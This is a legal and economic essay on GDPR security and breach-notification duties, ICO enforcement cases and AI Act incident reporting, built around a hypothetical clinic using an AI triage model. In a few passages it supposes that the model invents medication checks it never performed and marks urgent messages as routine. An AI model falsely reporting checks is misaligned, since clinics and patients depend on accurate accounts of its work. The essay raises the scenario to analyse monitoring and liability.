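Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers, and the processors that handle data on their behalf, to take security measures "appropriate to the risk". Whether a measure is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the measure's cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. Cost, likelihood and severity are also the three terms of the Hand formula. Article 32 lists regular testing of whether the measures work among the steps that may be appropriate, so the duty can include checking one's own defenses.

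Under Articles 5(2) and 24, a controller must also be able to demonstrate that it complies. It therefore needs evidence of its own care, whereas a defendant in a negligence case can usually wait for the injured person to produce evidence of carelessness.

The *Penalty Notice* (2020) issued to British Airways by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a standard that resembles negligence. Under this standard, a breach does not always mean that the controller broke the law. The regulator must avoid hindsight and ask which risks the controller knew of or could reasonably have foreseen, and which measures it could and should have had in place.

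The GDPR differs most from negligence in its enforcement. A regulator can impose a fine without proving that anyone was harmed, whereas a careless clinic owes nothing in negligence if its model happens to be sound. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating the basic principle of security, and half those amounts for violating Article 32. People whose data leaked can claim compensation separately.

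A regulator that can act before harm occurs can deter carelessness with much smaller fines. At a tracing probability of 0.3, the clinic saves $40,000 a year by not auditing its model. Suppose a regulator fines clinics only after a faulty model has hurt patients, and discovers one case in ten. Since one model in five is faulty, a clinic that does not audit has a 2% chance of a fine each year, and the fine must exceed $2 million to make auditing cheaper. If the regulator instead inspects one clinic in ten each year and fines any that has not audited, a fine just above $400,000 is enough. However, the best-known British security fines all followed a breach.

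### The controller must prove its precautions

In July 2019 the media reported that someone had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency and that personal data on millions of people had appeared online. Many of them sued for compensation, and one case reached the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023) held that fear of one's data being misused can itself count as damage.

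*A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements and Assessing the (In)Appropriateness* (2024) explains that, under the same ruling, a breach does not by itself show that a controller's security measures were inadequate, but the controller must prove that they were appropriate. According to the ICLR law report, a court must examine what the measures were, how the controller applied them and how they affected security in practice.

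This rule avoids strict liability, because a controller that took appropriate care can win even after a serious breach. It also removes much of the benefit of keeping no records, since a controller without them will struggle to prove that it took such care. It works like the presumption of fault that raised the clinic's tracing probability from 0.3 to 0.7. The requirement to look at practical effects also makes cosmetic compliance less useful. But the ruling concerns the security of personal data, so a patient whose treatment was delayed could not rely on it in an ordinary negligence claim.

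### Fines when managers did not know

The second ruling, in Case C-807/21, arose from a dispute between the property company Deutsche Wohnen and Berlin's public prosecutors. The city's data protection regulator had fined the company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. The CJEU (2023) had to decide whether a regulator can fine a company that was not at fault.

A controller can be fined under the GDPR only if it infringed the regulation intentionally or negligently, though the fault may lie with anyone acting on its behalf (Pingen 2024, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*). According to PwC's *ECJ imposition of a fine only in case of wrongful infringement*, the test is whether the controller "could not have been unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct". The company's management need not have committed the infringement or known about it.

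The test resembles constructive knowledge, but it concerns the controller's own conduct, not the intruder's. A company with no alarms on its administrator accounts may not know that someone is misusing them, but it almost certainly knows that it has no alarms. Not knowing about a breach is therefore no defense to a charge of failing to look for one. Senior managers also gain nothing by shielding themselves from bad news, though they might under California's rules on punitive damages.

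### British Airways

On June 22, 2018, an intruder entered British Airways' network with the login of an employee of Swissport, a cargo contractor. The account needed only a username and password, although the airline's policy required a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, for all remote access. The intruder found an administrator's password stored in plain text and used it to move between servers. In August the intruder altered the airline's website to also send customers' card details to a lookalike address, BAways.com. An outsider alerted the airline on September 5, and it stopped the leak within 90 minutes. By then the intruder had been inside for 75 days and may have obtained data on about 430,000 people.

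Several events could have revealed the intruder, including failed attempts to log in as a system administrator, the activation of a disabled guest account and the changes to the website's code. The ICO found that the airline did not produce or review logs well enough to detect such events. Staff needed approval to change the website, but no system detected unapproved changes. The ICO accepted that comprehensive monitoring of such a large network would be complex, but said the airline could have monitored high-risk actions such as the creation of administrator accounts.

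The ICO considered the failures especially serious because it was unclear whether the airline would ever have discovered the breach on its own. Under this approach, a firm risks a larger fine if it cannot detect its own failures.

The ICO rejected several British Airways arguments that a deployer might also try. The airline said that a risk assessment had justified leaving out the second login check, but it could not find the document, so the ICO could not conclude that the airline had weighed the risk properly. The airline also pointed to its security agreement with Swissport, but the ICO did not consider such agreements effective on their own. It would probably reject the same argument from a clinic that relied only on its developer's promises.

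The airline also argued that the intruder might have found another way in if better security had blocked the first. The ICO replied that this made no difference because it was penalizing the inadequate security. In a negligence case, the same argument could defeat the claim on causation.

The British Airways case also shows that logs can create a security risk. Since December 2015, a testing feature left on by mistake had been writing customers' card details into log files. The airline deleted these files after 95 days, which limited the exposure to about 108,000 cards. A clinic's logs carry a similar risk. Deleting them quickly reduces that risk but leaves less evidence for an audit.

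### Marriott

The intruder in Marriott's case went unnoticed for about four years. SCL's *Marriott fined £18.4m by ICO for breach involving 339m customer records* (2020) reports that the attack began in 2014 and affected an estimated 339 million customer records worldwide. Marriott bought the target, the hotel group Starwood, before anyone discovered the attack. Marriott's chief executive told a US Senate subcommittee in 2019 that a monitoring tool had flagged an unusual database query in September 2018 and the contractor running the database had passed on the alert.

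According to Hunton Privacy Blog's *ICO Fines Marriott International £18.4 Million for Security Breach* (2020), two of the four main failures the ICO identified were insufficient monitoring of privileged accounts and of databases. Bird & Bird's *Information Commissioner fines Marriott International Inc. £18.4 million* notes that better monitoring would not have prevented the attack but would have made earlier detection more likely. The barge owner in *Carroll Towing* was at fault for a similar reason.

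Marriott acquired a system that another company had built and attackers had already breached. The ICO fined Marriott for its own failures after the GDPR took effect. Simmons & Simmons' *Marriott penalty notice* gives that period as May 25 to September 17, 2018, less than four months of a four-year intrusion. The lesson for deployers is that acquiring a system with a hidden fault does not excuse a failure to monitor it afterwards.

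### Capita

Capita, a British outsourcing company, had working security alerts but too few people to respond to them. On March 22, 2023, an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file, and security software sent a high-priority alert within ten minutes. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) records that Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour but took 58 hours to isolate the computer. By then the intruder had control of an administrator account, gained in just over four hours. A week after the first alert, the intruder began copying data on more than 6.6 million people, and on March 31 disabled Capita's systems with ransomware.

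Capita often had only one analyst on duty to handle alerts, while the ICO considered three typical for a company of its size. Since November 2022 Capita had answered fewer than 30% of its high-priority alerts on time. The ICO found that the theft would probably not have happened if Capita had responded within one hour, or even four.

Capita objected that the one-hour target was an internal ambition, not a legal duty. The ICO replied that it had to judge how the company's security worked in practice, and it compared Capita with 16 similar services, whose targets averaged just over an hour. A company's own rules can count against it, as the Stratosphere harassment case showed. But because the ICO also looked at other services, a vaguer target would probably not have helped Capita.

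The ICO treats an infringement as negligent if the company breached the duty of care that data protection law requires. Capita's senior managers knew that the security team was struggling, and earlier tests had warned of weaknesses in the network. The ICO added that if the managers had not known about the team's performance, they "ought to have been aware" of it, so it could fall back on constructive knowledge if its evidence of actual knowledge fell short.

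Capita also argued that nobody had suffered significant harm. The ICO accepted that the evidence showed none and considered the infringement less grave as a result, but it still imposed a fine because the potential for harm was high.

Capita Pension Solutions, a Capita company that processed data as a supplier to 325 pension customers, had to pay £6 million of the £14 million fine. The ICO noted that these customers had security duties of their own, so the GDPR can give both supplier and customer a reason to take care. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would usually release the deployer from the case.

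Capita's records made the case easier to prove. The ICO used the company's response-time figures to date the failure to at least September 2022, and the time stamps on the alert to establish the 58-hour delay. British Airways' much poorer logs did not protect it from a fine.

### From the proposed fine to the final one

Alston & Bird mention that the ICO has recently penalized others for similar failings, including the genetic-testing company 23andMe. An intruder had used stolen passwords to open 23andMe customers' accounts.

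| Company and year of fine | What went unnoticed or unanswered | For how long | Who discovered it | Fine proposed | Fine imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways, 2020 | An intruder who copied customers' card details | 75 days | An outsider | £183.39 million | £20 million |
| Marriott, 2020 | An intruder in Starwood's systems | About four years | A contractor, after an automatic alert | £99 million | £18.4 million |
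| 23andMe, 2025 | An intruder in customers' accounts | About five months | An employee who saw the data for sale online | £4.59 million | £2.31 million |
| Capita, 2025 | A high-priority security alert | 58 hours | Capita's own software | £45 million | £14 million |

The pandemic explains little of the reduction in the British Airways and Marriott fines. After British Airways objected, the ICO stopped using a draft internal procedure for setting fines and set the fine at £30 million before discounts. It then took off 20% for mitigating factors and £4 million because of Covid-19. ITPro's *Marriott International fined £18.4m for 2014 data breach* reports similar steps for Marriott, from £28 million to £22.4 million and then £18.4 million.

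The ICO's formula produced a total fine of £58.1 million for Capita. The ICO considered this disproportionate, partly because two companies in one group would be paying for the same events, and partly because of Capita's finances and admission of liability. It cut the total to £20.3 million, then to £14 million in return for a settlement. The final amount was about 0.6% of Capita's annual turnover.

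A company deciding what to spend on monitoring should give more weight to final fines than to proposed ones. Suppose that adding two analysts to every shift takes ten people at £60,000 each, or £600,000 a year. If the only loss they could prevent were a £14 million fine, they would have to reduce the yearly chance of it by more than 4 percentage points to justify that cost. But Capita also told investors in 2023 that the attack would cost it up to £25 million. Including the full £25 million, a reduction of about 1.5 points is enough. The clinic would have smaller direct losses to avoid.

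### How rare fines are, and who receives them

GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Marriott International, Inc* ranks the Marriott fine 29th among 3,051 recorded fines for GDPR infringements of every kind. Only 28 of the recorded fines are British. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2025, or about 132,000 in total, which is more than forty times the number of fines in the tracker's entire record. Many notifications concern small mistakes, such as an email sent to the wrong person, so the chance of a fine after a serious breach must be higher than this comparison suggests, though these totals do not show how much higher.

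Breaches that nobody discovers almost always go unpunished. British Airways, Marriott and Capita all notified the ICO themselves, as the GDPR generally requires within 72 hours of learning of a breach. Without a warning from outside, British Airways would have had nothing to report. The published decisions therefore provide little information about firms whose monitoring was so poor that they never learned of an intrusion.

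The exposure effect that Arlen and Kraakman described can therefore discourage a firm from improving its monitoring if it leaves other security weaknesses unfixed. Suppose a firm has serious weaknesses that would bring a £14 million fine if a breach came to light. Without monitoring, 40% of breaches come to light, so each breach costs the firm an average of £5.6 million in fines. If the firm buys an alarm system but doesn't fix its other weaknesses, perhaps 80% come to light, and the average rises to £11.2 million. The firm gains only if the alarm prevents more than half of the breaches, or cuts the fines by more than half by helping the firm stop intruders sooner. A firm that brings all its security up to the required standard avoids this problem.

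The ICO considers how long an infringement lasted and what the firm did to limit the damage, which gives firms some reason to find breaches early. It has been less consistent in crediting firms for reporting them. It counted British Airways' prompt notifications in the airline's favor, but gave Capita no credit for notifying within about 14 hours of the ransomware attack, because the law already required notification.

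Capita complained that the ICO had treated it more harshly than similar businesses with comparable incidents. The ICO answered that it judges each case on its facts and may choose which to pursue. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court* (2024) in Case C-768/21 likewise held that a regulator need not impose a fine that is not necessary to remedy the infringement. This discretion lets regulators concentrate on the worst cases, but it also makes the consequences of reporting a breach hard for a firm to predict. The cases do not establish that reporting makes a fine more likely, because breaches that firms successfully conceal cannot be compared with reported ones.

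### Do the fines deter?

The law requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the ICO stated that Capita's fine would deter Capita and other organizations. It gave reasons for this but no measurements. One reason was that the public did not know how the intruder had moved through Capita's network. Publishing those details may well help other firms, but they can learn from them whether or not they fear a fine.

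The timing of the companies' improvements is also weak evidence for deterrence. British Airways had fully installed a new monitoring tool by November 2018, almost two years before its fine. Capita more than doubled its number of security analysts by early 2024, a year before the ICO proposed a fine. The prospect of a penalty may have influenced both companies, but so may the expensive and embarrassing attacks they had just suffered. The British Airways and Marriott decisions were public from October 2020, yet two years later Capita was still leaving most of its high-priority alerts unanswered for over an hour. Capita's failure does not show that the earlier fines had no effect on other companies.

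Fines can cost listed companies more than the amount they pay. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford et al., 2023) examined 25 announcements of fines and found that share prices fell by about 1% on average within three days, relative to what the market would predict. For most of the companies, the loss in market value was much larger than the fine. Such losses give managers reason to fear fines, but the study did not measure whether they improved security as a result. Privately owned deployers, such as a private clinic, do not face this added loss because they have no publicly traded shares.

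Better evidence of deterrence comes from pollution control. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one additional fine against an American pulp and paper mill reduced the rate of violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's stronger reputation, so mills that had not been fined also improved. The mills had to measure and report their discharges every month, so the researchers could count violations whether or not anyone had complained. Controllers do not file monthly measurements of their security, so a fall in reported breaches after a large fine could mean either that firms had become more secure or that fewer of them were finding and reporting their breaches.

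## GDPR breach notification and the fear of self-incrimination

The GDPR requires organizations to report their own data breaches, so regulators usually learn of a security failure from the company that suffered it. A company that monitors its systems well will find more breaches and have more to report. A clinic would face the same problem if it had to report its AI model's failures.

### Who must tell whom

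Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access. Articles 33 and 34 create three duties to notify others of a breach.

| Who must tell | Whom | When the duty applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor (the supplier) | Controller | After any breach of the data it handles for that controller | Without undue delay |
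| Controller | Regulator | Unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Controller | People affected | If the breach is likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |

The controller's report must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the response, with approximate numbers of people and records where possible. The controller can send details in phases, and must give reasons if it reports after 72 hours. It does not have to contact the people affected if, for example, strong encryption made the stolen data unreadable. Failing to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, on top of any fine for poor security.

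The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) give the example of a hospital that temporarily loses access to critical medical data, which can put patients at risk because the hospital may have to cancel operations. A media company that cannot send its newsletter for a few hours probably does not have to report the outage.

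These duties would cover only some of the clinic's problems. If its model emailed one patient's record to another, that would be a data breach. Marking an urgent message as routine might harm a patient much more, but it probably would not count as a breach because no security measure would have failed.

Article 33(5) also requires controllers to document every breach, including those they don't have to report. The record must cover the facts, the effects and the remedial action, so that the regulator can check whether the controller complied. American lawyers who told hacked companies not to commission written reports would have to change their advice in Europe, because keeping no record is an infringement there. They could still discourage a report on what the company should have done better, because Article 33(5) does not expressly require one.

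According to the EDPB, a supplier acting as a processor must tell the controller once it has established that a breach occurred, without waiting for the controller to assess the risk. If one incident affects several customers, the processor must report the details to each of them. Suppose the clinic's developer runs the model as a processor for 100 clinics. It would have to tell every affected clinic about a leak of patients' data, but the GDPR would not require it to tell them that the model invents medication checks.

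### When the 72 hours begin

The deadline runs from when the controller becomes "aware" of the breach, which the EDPB interprets as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, the controller may investigate briefly without counting as aware. But it must start the investigation promptly, and a controller that ignores a warning about a real breach may have failed to notify.

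On its own, this definition would reward companies that don't monitor for breaches. British Airways, for example, could report its 75-day breach on time because it didn't know about the breach until an outsider told it. The EDPB addresses this by reading the GDPR as requiring controllers to make sure they become aware of breaches promptly. It suggests tools that analyze logs and raise alerts, and internal procedures for reporting breaches to the right managers. A company with no such measures may meet the 72-hour deadline and still be liable for inadequate security.

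The Irish Data Protection Commission went further in its 2020 decision on Twitter. Twitter's Irish company was the controller for European users, and its American parent was the processor. A bug in the Android app could make users' private tweets public if they changed their account's email address. It affected at least 88,726 European users between September 2017 and January 2019.

An outside researcher reported the Twitter bug on December 26, 2018. By January 3, the American company's lawyers had decided to treat it as an incident, but staff did not follow the procedure for bringing in the data protection officer, so the Irish company did not learn of the breach until January 7. It notified the regulator the next day and argued that it had met the deadline.

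The Irish regulator found that Twitter's Irish company should have been aware of the breach by January 3 at the latest. A controller must have an effective process for its processor to report breaches, and gets no extra time when that process fails. The regulator fined the company €450,000 for notifying late and for keeping records that did not allow the regulator to verify compliance. It had first proposed a fine of no more than $300,000, but regulators in other countries objected and the EDPB told it to impose a higher one.

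The Twitter decision applies constructive knowledge to a reporting deadline. Under the EDPB's guidance, a controller is in principle aware of a breach once its processor has reported it, so a controller could benefit from a slow processor. After the decision, a controller that relies on this guidance has to show that it had sound arrangements for hearing from its processor. However, the two Twitter companies belonged to the same group, and a clinic has much less influence over how a large developer handles incidents.

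Delay inside a single company can have the same result. Criminals telephoned staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates and tricked them into giving away their logins for the travel site Booking.com. The criminals obtained data on 4,109 customers, including the credit card details of 283. The Dutch regulator found that Booking.com knew of the breach on January 13, 2019, but did not report it until February 7, 22 days late. In 2021, the regulator announced a €475,000 fine for the delay.

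### Reporting too little

In September 2018, attackers took over Facebook accounts using a flaw in "View As", a feature that shows users how their profile looks to others. The breach affected about 29 million accounts, some 3 million of them in Europe. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, notified the Irish regulator, which fined it €251 million in December 2024.

Only €11 million of Meta's €251 million fine concerned reporting. Of that, €8 million was for omitting information from its notification that it could and should have included, and €3 million was for failing to document the facts of each breach and the steps it took in response. The remaining €240 million was for failing to build data protection into the product's design and default settings.

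The Meta decision gives companies a reason to report fully, but it also shows why they might hesitate to report at all. More than 95% of the fine was for weaknesses in the product that Meta had notified the regulator about. Meta could hardly have concealed a breach of that size. Concealment would be a more realistic option for a clinic that had found a small leak nobody else knew about.

### Can a company refuse to report itself?

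In criminal law, the privilege against self-incrimination protects people from having to help prove their own guilt. Companies get less protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's highest court held that the European Commission could require a company to provide facts and documents, even if they helped to prove an infringement, but could not force it to give answers that amounted to admitting one.

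In a breach notification, an organization mainly has to report facts. The clinic would have to say that an outsider had copied 2,000 patient records, but not that its security had been inadequate. The regulator could then ask how the outsider got in. The GDPR's recitals state that a notification may lead the regulator to intervene.

Section 43(4) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows authorities to use a breach notification in proceedings to fine the notifying party only if that party consents. Section 42(4) applies the same rule to criminal proceedings. Both sections cover reports to regulators and messages to the people affected.

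German lawyers disagree about how far the protection extends. On a narrow reading, the regulator cannot use the notification as evidence but can investigate the breach and use what it finds. A broader reading would also exclude evidence that the regulator found only because of the notification. Some also doubt that a national law can limit the GDPR's fines in this way, particularly for companies, which have a weaker privilege against self-incrimination than individuals. Under either reading, the regulator can still order improvements and customers can still claim compensation.

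One of Germany's first GDPR fines went to a company that had reported its own breach. In September 2018 the chat service Knuddels notified the regulator in Baden-Württemberg that hackers had stolen the email addresses and passwords of about 330,000 users. Knuddels had stored the passwords in plain text. The regulator fined it €20,000 for inadequate security and said that its exemplary cooperation had helped to keep the fine low. The stolen data had already appeared online, so the breach would probably have been discovered even if Knuddels had not reported it.

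Elsewhere in the EU, companies have to rely on regulators' leniency. Article 83(2) requires regulators to consider how far a company cooperated and whether it reported the infringement itself. But under the EDPB's guidelines on calculating fines, a notification is neutral if the law required it. The British regulator gave Capita no credit for the same reason. A company can still reduce its fine by doing more than the law requires, such as helping victims quickly.

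The GDPR therefore offers little of the discount for reporting that Arlen and Kraakman consider necessary. Instead, it adds a second infringement if a company is caught not reporting a breach. Both methods set a higher penalty for companies that don't report a breach than for those that do, but the GDPR's method works only if the regulator can discover unreported breaches.

### Concealment or ignorance?

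Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, use an economic model to study whether regulators can enforce a duty to report breaches. In the model, firms report breaches to an authority, which uses the information to help other firms protect themselves. Since a firm gains little from its own report, the authority audits firms and penalizes those with unreported breaches. An audit can reveal that a breach happened, but not whether the firm concealed it or never noticed it.

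Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be hard to set a penalty at which the law benefits society, even if the reports are very useful to others. Firms stay silent when penalties are low, but high penalties also fall on firms that had nothing to report because they had not detected the breach.

An invented example shows how this affects monitoring. A firm has a 20% chance of a breach each year. Monitoring costs €20,000 a year and detects 80% of breaches. Reporting a breach costs the firm €300,000 in inquiries, claims and lost customers. The regulator discovers one in ten unreported breaches and can impose a fine of €5 million, so failing to report costs an average of €500,000 per breach if the fine applies. The table gives the firm's average yearly cost under three rules, excluding any direct damage from the breach and assuming that the regulator can use the firm's logs to prove what the firm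 knew.

| What the firm does | Fine only for proven concealment | Fine for every unreported breach | Fine if reasonable monitoring would have revealed the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not monitor | €0 | €100,000 | €80,000 |
| Monitors and reports what it finds | €68,000 | €88,000 | €68,000 |
| Monitors and conceals what it finds | €100,000 | €120,000 | €100,000 |

If the regulator punishes only proven concealment, the firm does best by not monitoring. If it punishes every unreported breach, monitoring and reporting is the cheapest choice, but the firm still pays an average of €20,000 a year for breaches its monitoring missed. The last rule avoids this by punishing the firm only for unreported breaches it should have known about. This rule resembles the EDPB's position and the Twitter decision, and it requires the regulator to judge how good the firm's monitoring was as well as find the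 breach.

It also takes a larger fine to make a firm look for breaches than to make it report one it has found. In the example, a firm that has found a breach will report it if the fine exceeds €3 million. But the firm will pay for monitoring only if the fine exceeds €4.25 million, because monitoring itself costs money and leads to expensive reports. With a fine of €4 million, regulators would see firms reporting every breach they knew about and might not realize that others had stopped looking.

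Protection like Germany's can narrow this gap. Suppose €100,000 of the €300,000 cost of reporting comes from fines for weaknesses the report reveals. If the law removed those fines, the other €200,000, from customers and their lawyers, would remain, and a penalty of €3.25 million would be enough to make the firm monitor. The protection should not extend to a firm that monitors badly, because it would then also remove the fine that makes monitoring worthwhile.

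Penalties for late reports have been much smaller than these thresholds. With a 10% chance of discovery and a fine the size of Booking.com's, the expected fine for staying silent would be less than €50,000 per breach. But Booking.com did eventually report, and deliberate concealment can bring much larger penalties. In 2016 Uber paid hackers $100,000 to delete data on 57 million passengers and drivers, and kept the breach secret for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with American states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation, a charge he would not have faced if Uber had never noticed the theft.

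In a related paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), Laube and Böhme distinguish spending on preventing breaches from spending on detecting them. Depending on how regulators enforce the duty to report, firms may move money from detection to prevention. This can be good for a company that controls its own network, but the clinic cannot retrain its model, so it can do little besides detection.

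### What notification laws have achieved

The best evidence on the effects of notification comes from the United States, where in 2003 states began requiring companies to tell customers about breaches. States adopted these laws at different times, which let Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) study their effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* They compared the rates of identity theft that consumers reported to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

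The effect is modest, and the study could not identify its cause. Companies may have improved their security to avoid sending embarrassing letters, or customers who received the letters may have canceled their cards. Only the first would be evidence that a duty to report encourages care. The figures also depend on victims reporting identity theft, so if the laws made them more likely to report it, the true reduction was larger. The result is more relevant to the GDPR's duty to tell the people affected than to its duty to tell regulators.

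The second explanation is less encouraging for a clinic. Someone whose card number has leaked can cancel the card, but a patient who learns that a model delayed an urgent message last month can do little about it. Telling patients quickly could still help those whose condition remains untreated.

Other research confirms that companies conceal some bad news. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that listed American companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack and about 3.6% in the month an outsider revealed a withheld one. Amir, Levi and Livne infer that managers withheld the more severe attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself, and the data omit attacks that nobody ever revealed.

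Companies also have reason to fear lawsuits after telling customers about a breach. *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) examined federal lawsuits over breaches between 2000 and 2010. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times as high if people had suffered financial harm, but about six times lower if the company offered free credit monitoring. The companies that offered it may have differed in other ways, but the finding suggests that prompt help for victims can reduce the risk of being sued after reporting a breach.

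None of these studies measured whether notification laws led companies to detect more breaches. A rise in reports could mean more attacks, better detection or greater willingness to report.

### Too many reports

DLA Piper counted an average of 443 breach notifications a day to European regulators in the year to January 2026, up 22% from the year before. Ireland's regulator received 7,781 valid notifications in 2024, and about half concerned letters or emails sent to the wrong person.

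Complaints about over-reporting began soon after the GDPR took effect. In September 2018 James Dipple-Johnstone, then the UK's deputy information commissioner, said his office was receiving roughly 500 calls a week about breaches. Around a third came from organizations that decided, after talking to his staff, that they had no duty to report. Some organizations reported everything because they wanted to be transparent or to protect themselves.

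This caution is rational for an individual company. Reporting a misdirected email takes little time and rarely leads to a fine, whereas failing to report one that turns out to matter is an infringement. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows how the same caution can make banks' reports of suspected money laundering less useful. If the penalty for missing a suspicious transaction is very high, banks report so many harmless transactions that the authorities cannot pick out the important cases.

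Companies can over-report trivial breaches while under-reporting serious ones. Companies that used the EPA's audit policy mostly disclosed missing paperwork, and a company may likewise report a misdirected letter more readily than an intrusion that reveals years of neglect. The number of notifications alone is therefore weak evidence that companies are open about their breaches.

### The proposed reform

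In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the notification rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Controllers would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. They would report through a single EU entry point, which would also receive reports required by several cybersecurity laws. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported the higher threshold and the longer deadline but objected to other parts of the package.

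The member states' governments spent most of 2026 working on their response in the Council of the EU. The Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept the higher threshold for reporting breaches. Controllers would still have to assess and document every breach, including those they did not report. The EDPB would draw up a common form and lists of circumstances that do and do not usually create a high risk.

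The Council agreed its position on October 21. It includes the 96-hour deadline, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). But the governments rejected the single EU entry point. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that each country would have its own instead, with an information point at EU level. A company with a breach in several countries would gain less from this than from the Commission's version, although the Council also wants more uniform rules for cross-border reports.

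The European Parliament has not agreed its position, so negotiations between the two institutions cannot begin. The privacy campaign group noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments that members have proposed on data protection and online privacy. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because of a split within its largest group, the center-right EPP. In March, EU leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026. The 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold remain in force for now.

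A higher reporting threshold could make monitoring more attractive. A company that found a minor breach would have to record and fix it but not tell the regulator, so looking for breaches would lead to fewer costly reports. Regulators would also have fewer reports to read. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are serious, and has time to investigate 100 chosen at random. It will find about 5 of the serious breaches. If the higher threshold reduces the total to 200, including all 50 serious ones, the regulator will find about 25.

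But each company would decide whether its own breach created a high risk, and would have a reason to decide that it didn't. If companies misclassified ten of the 50 serious breaches, the regulator would receive 190 reports and find about 21 of the 40 serious breaches among them. That is still more than 5, but the ten hidden breaches might be the worst. The duty to document every breach would become more important, because regulators could inspect a sample of companies' records and check the decisions not to report. A company that never looked for breaches would have empty records, so regulators would also need to inspect its monitoring.

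The longer deadline would matter less. An extra day would give a company more time to establish the facts, but the GDPR already lets it report them in phases. The 96 hours would begin only when the company became aware of the breach, so a company that took a year to detect an intrusion would not have to report it any sooner.

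## Duties to report serious AI incidents

The GDPR's duty to report data breaches would probably not apply if a clinic's model marked an urgent message as routine. Newer laws cover failures of AI itself. Of the three most prominent, only the EU's AI Act imposes duties on ordinary deployers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that develop the most advanced models.

### What the AI Act requires of deployers

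Article 26 of the AI Act covers deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or sort emergency patients. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July 2026. Deployers must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions and keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months.

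A deployer that has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must tell the developer or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and must stop using the system. If it identifies a "serious incident", it must tell the developer immediately, and then the authority and any importer or distributor. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to

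- a death or serious harm to someone's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Unlike negligence law, Article 26 can penalize a deployer for failing to monitor a model that turns out to be sound. But the duty depends heavily on the developer's instructions. If they don't mention comparing the checks a model reports with the files it opened, a clinic could follow them and still miss checks the model invented. A court hearing a negligence claim could expect the clinic to do more than the instructions require.

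Deployers do not have these duties yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic that bought its model in 2026 might therefore never have to comply.

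The clinic's system may also not count as high-risk. The Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which clearly covers systems used in a hospital's emergency department but may not cover one used for a clinic's ordinary inbox. Below, we assume that the clinic is in the EU, its system counts as emergency triage, and Article 26 already applies.

### What developers must report

Under Article 73, the developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days if someone dies and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. Before telling the authority, the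 developer may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

The words "where applicable, the deployer" could mean that the developer's 15 days to report begin when the clinic learns of an injury. A cautious developer would therefore want a contract that requires the clinic to tell it about any injury immediately.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73, and no final guidance appears to have followed. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that, under the draft, the developer's reporting duties pass to the deployer if the developer does not answer within 24 hours. A small clinic could then have to write a technical report about a model it cannot inspect. DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism that the definition of a serious incident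 uses vague terms. For instance, a clinic may not know whether a delay that leads to three extra days in hospital counts as "serious harm".

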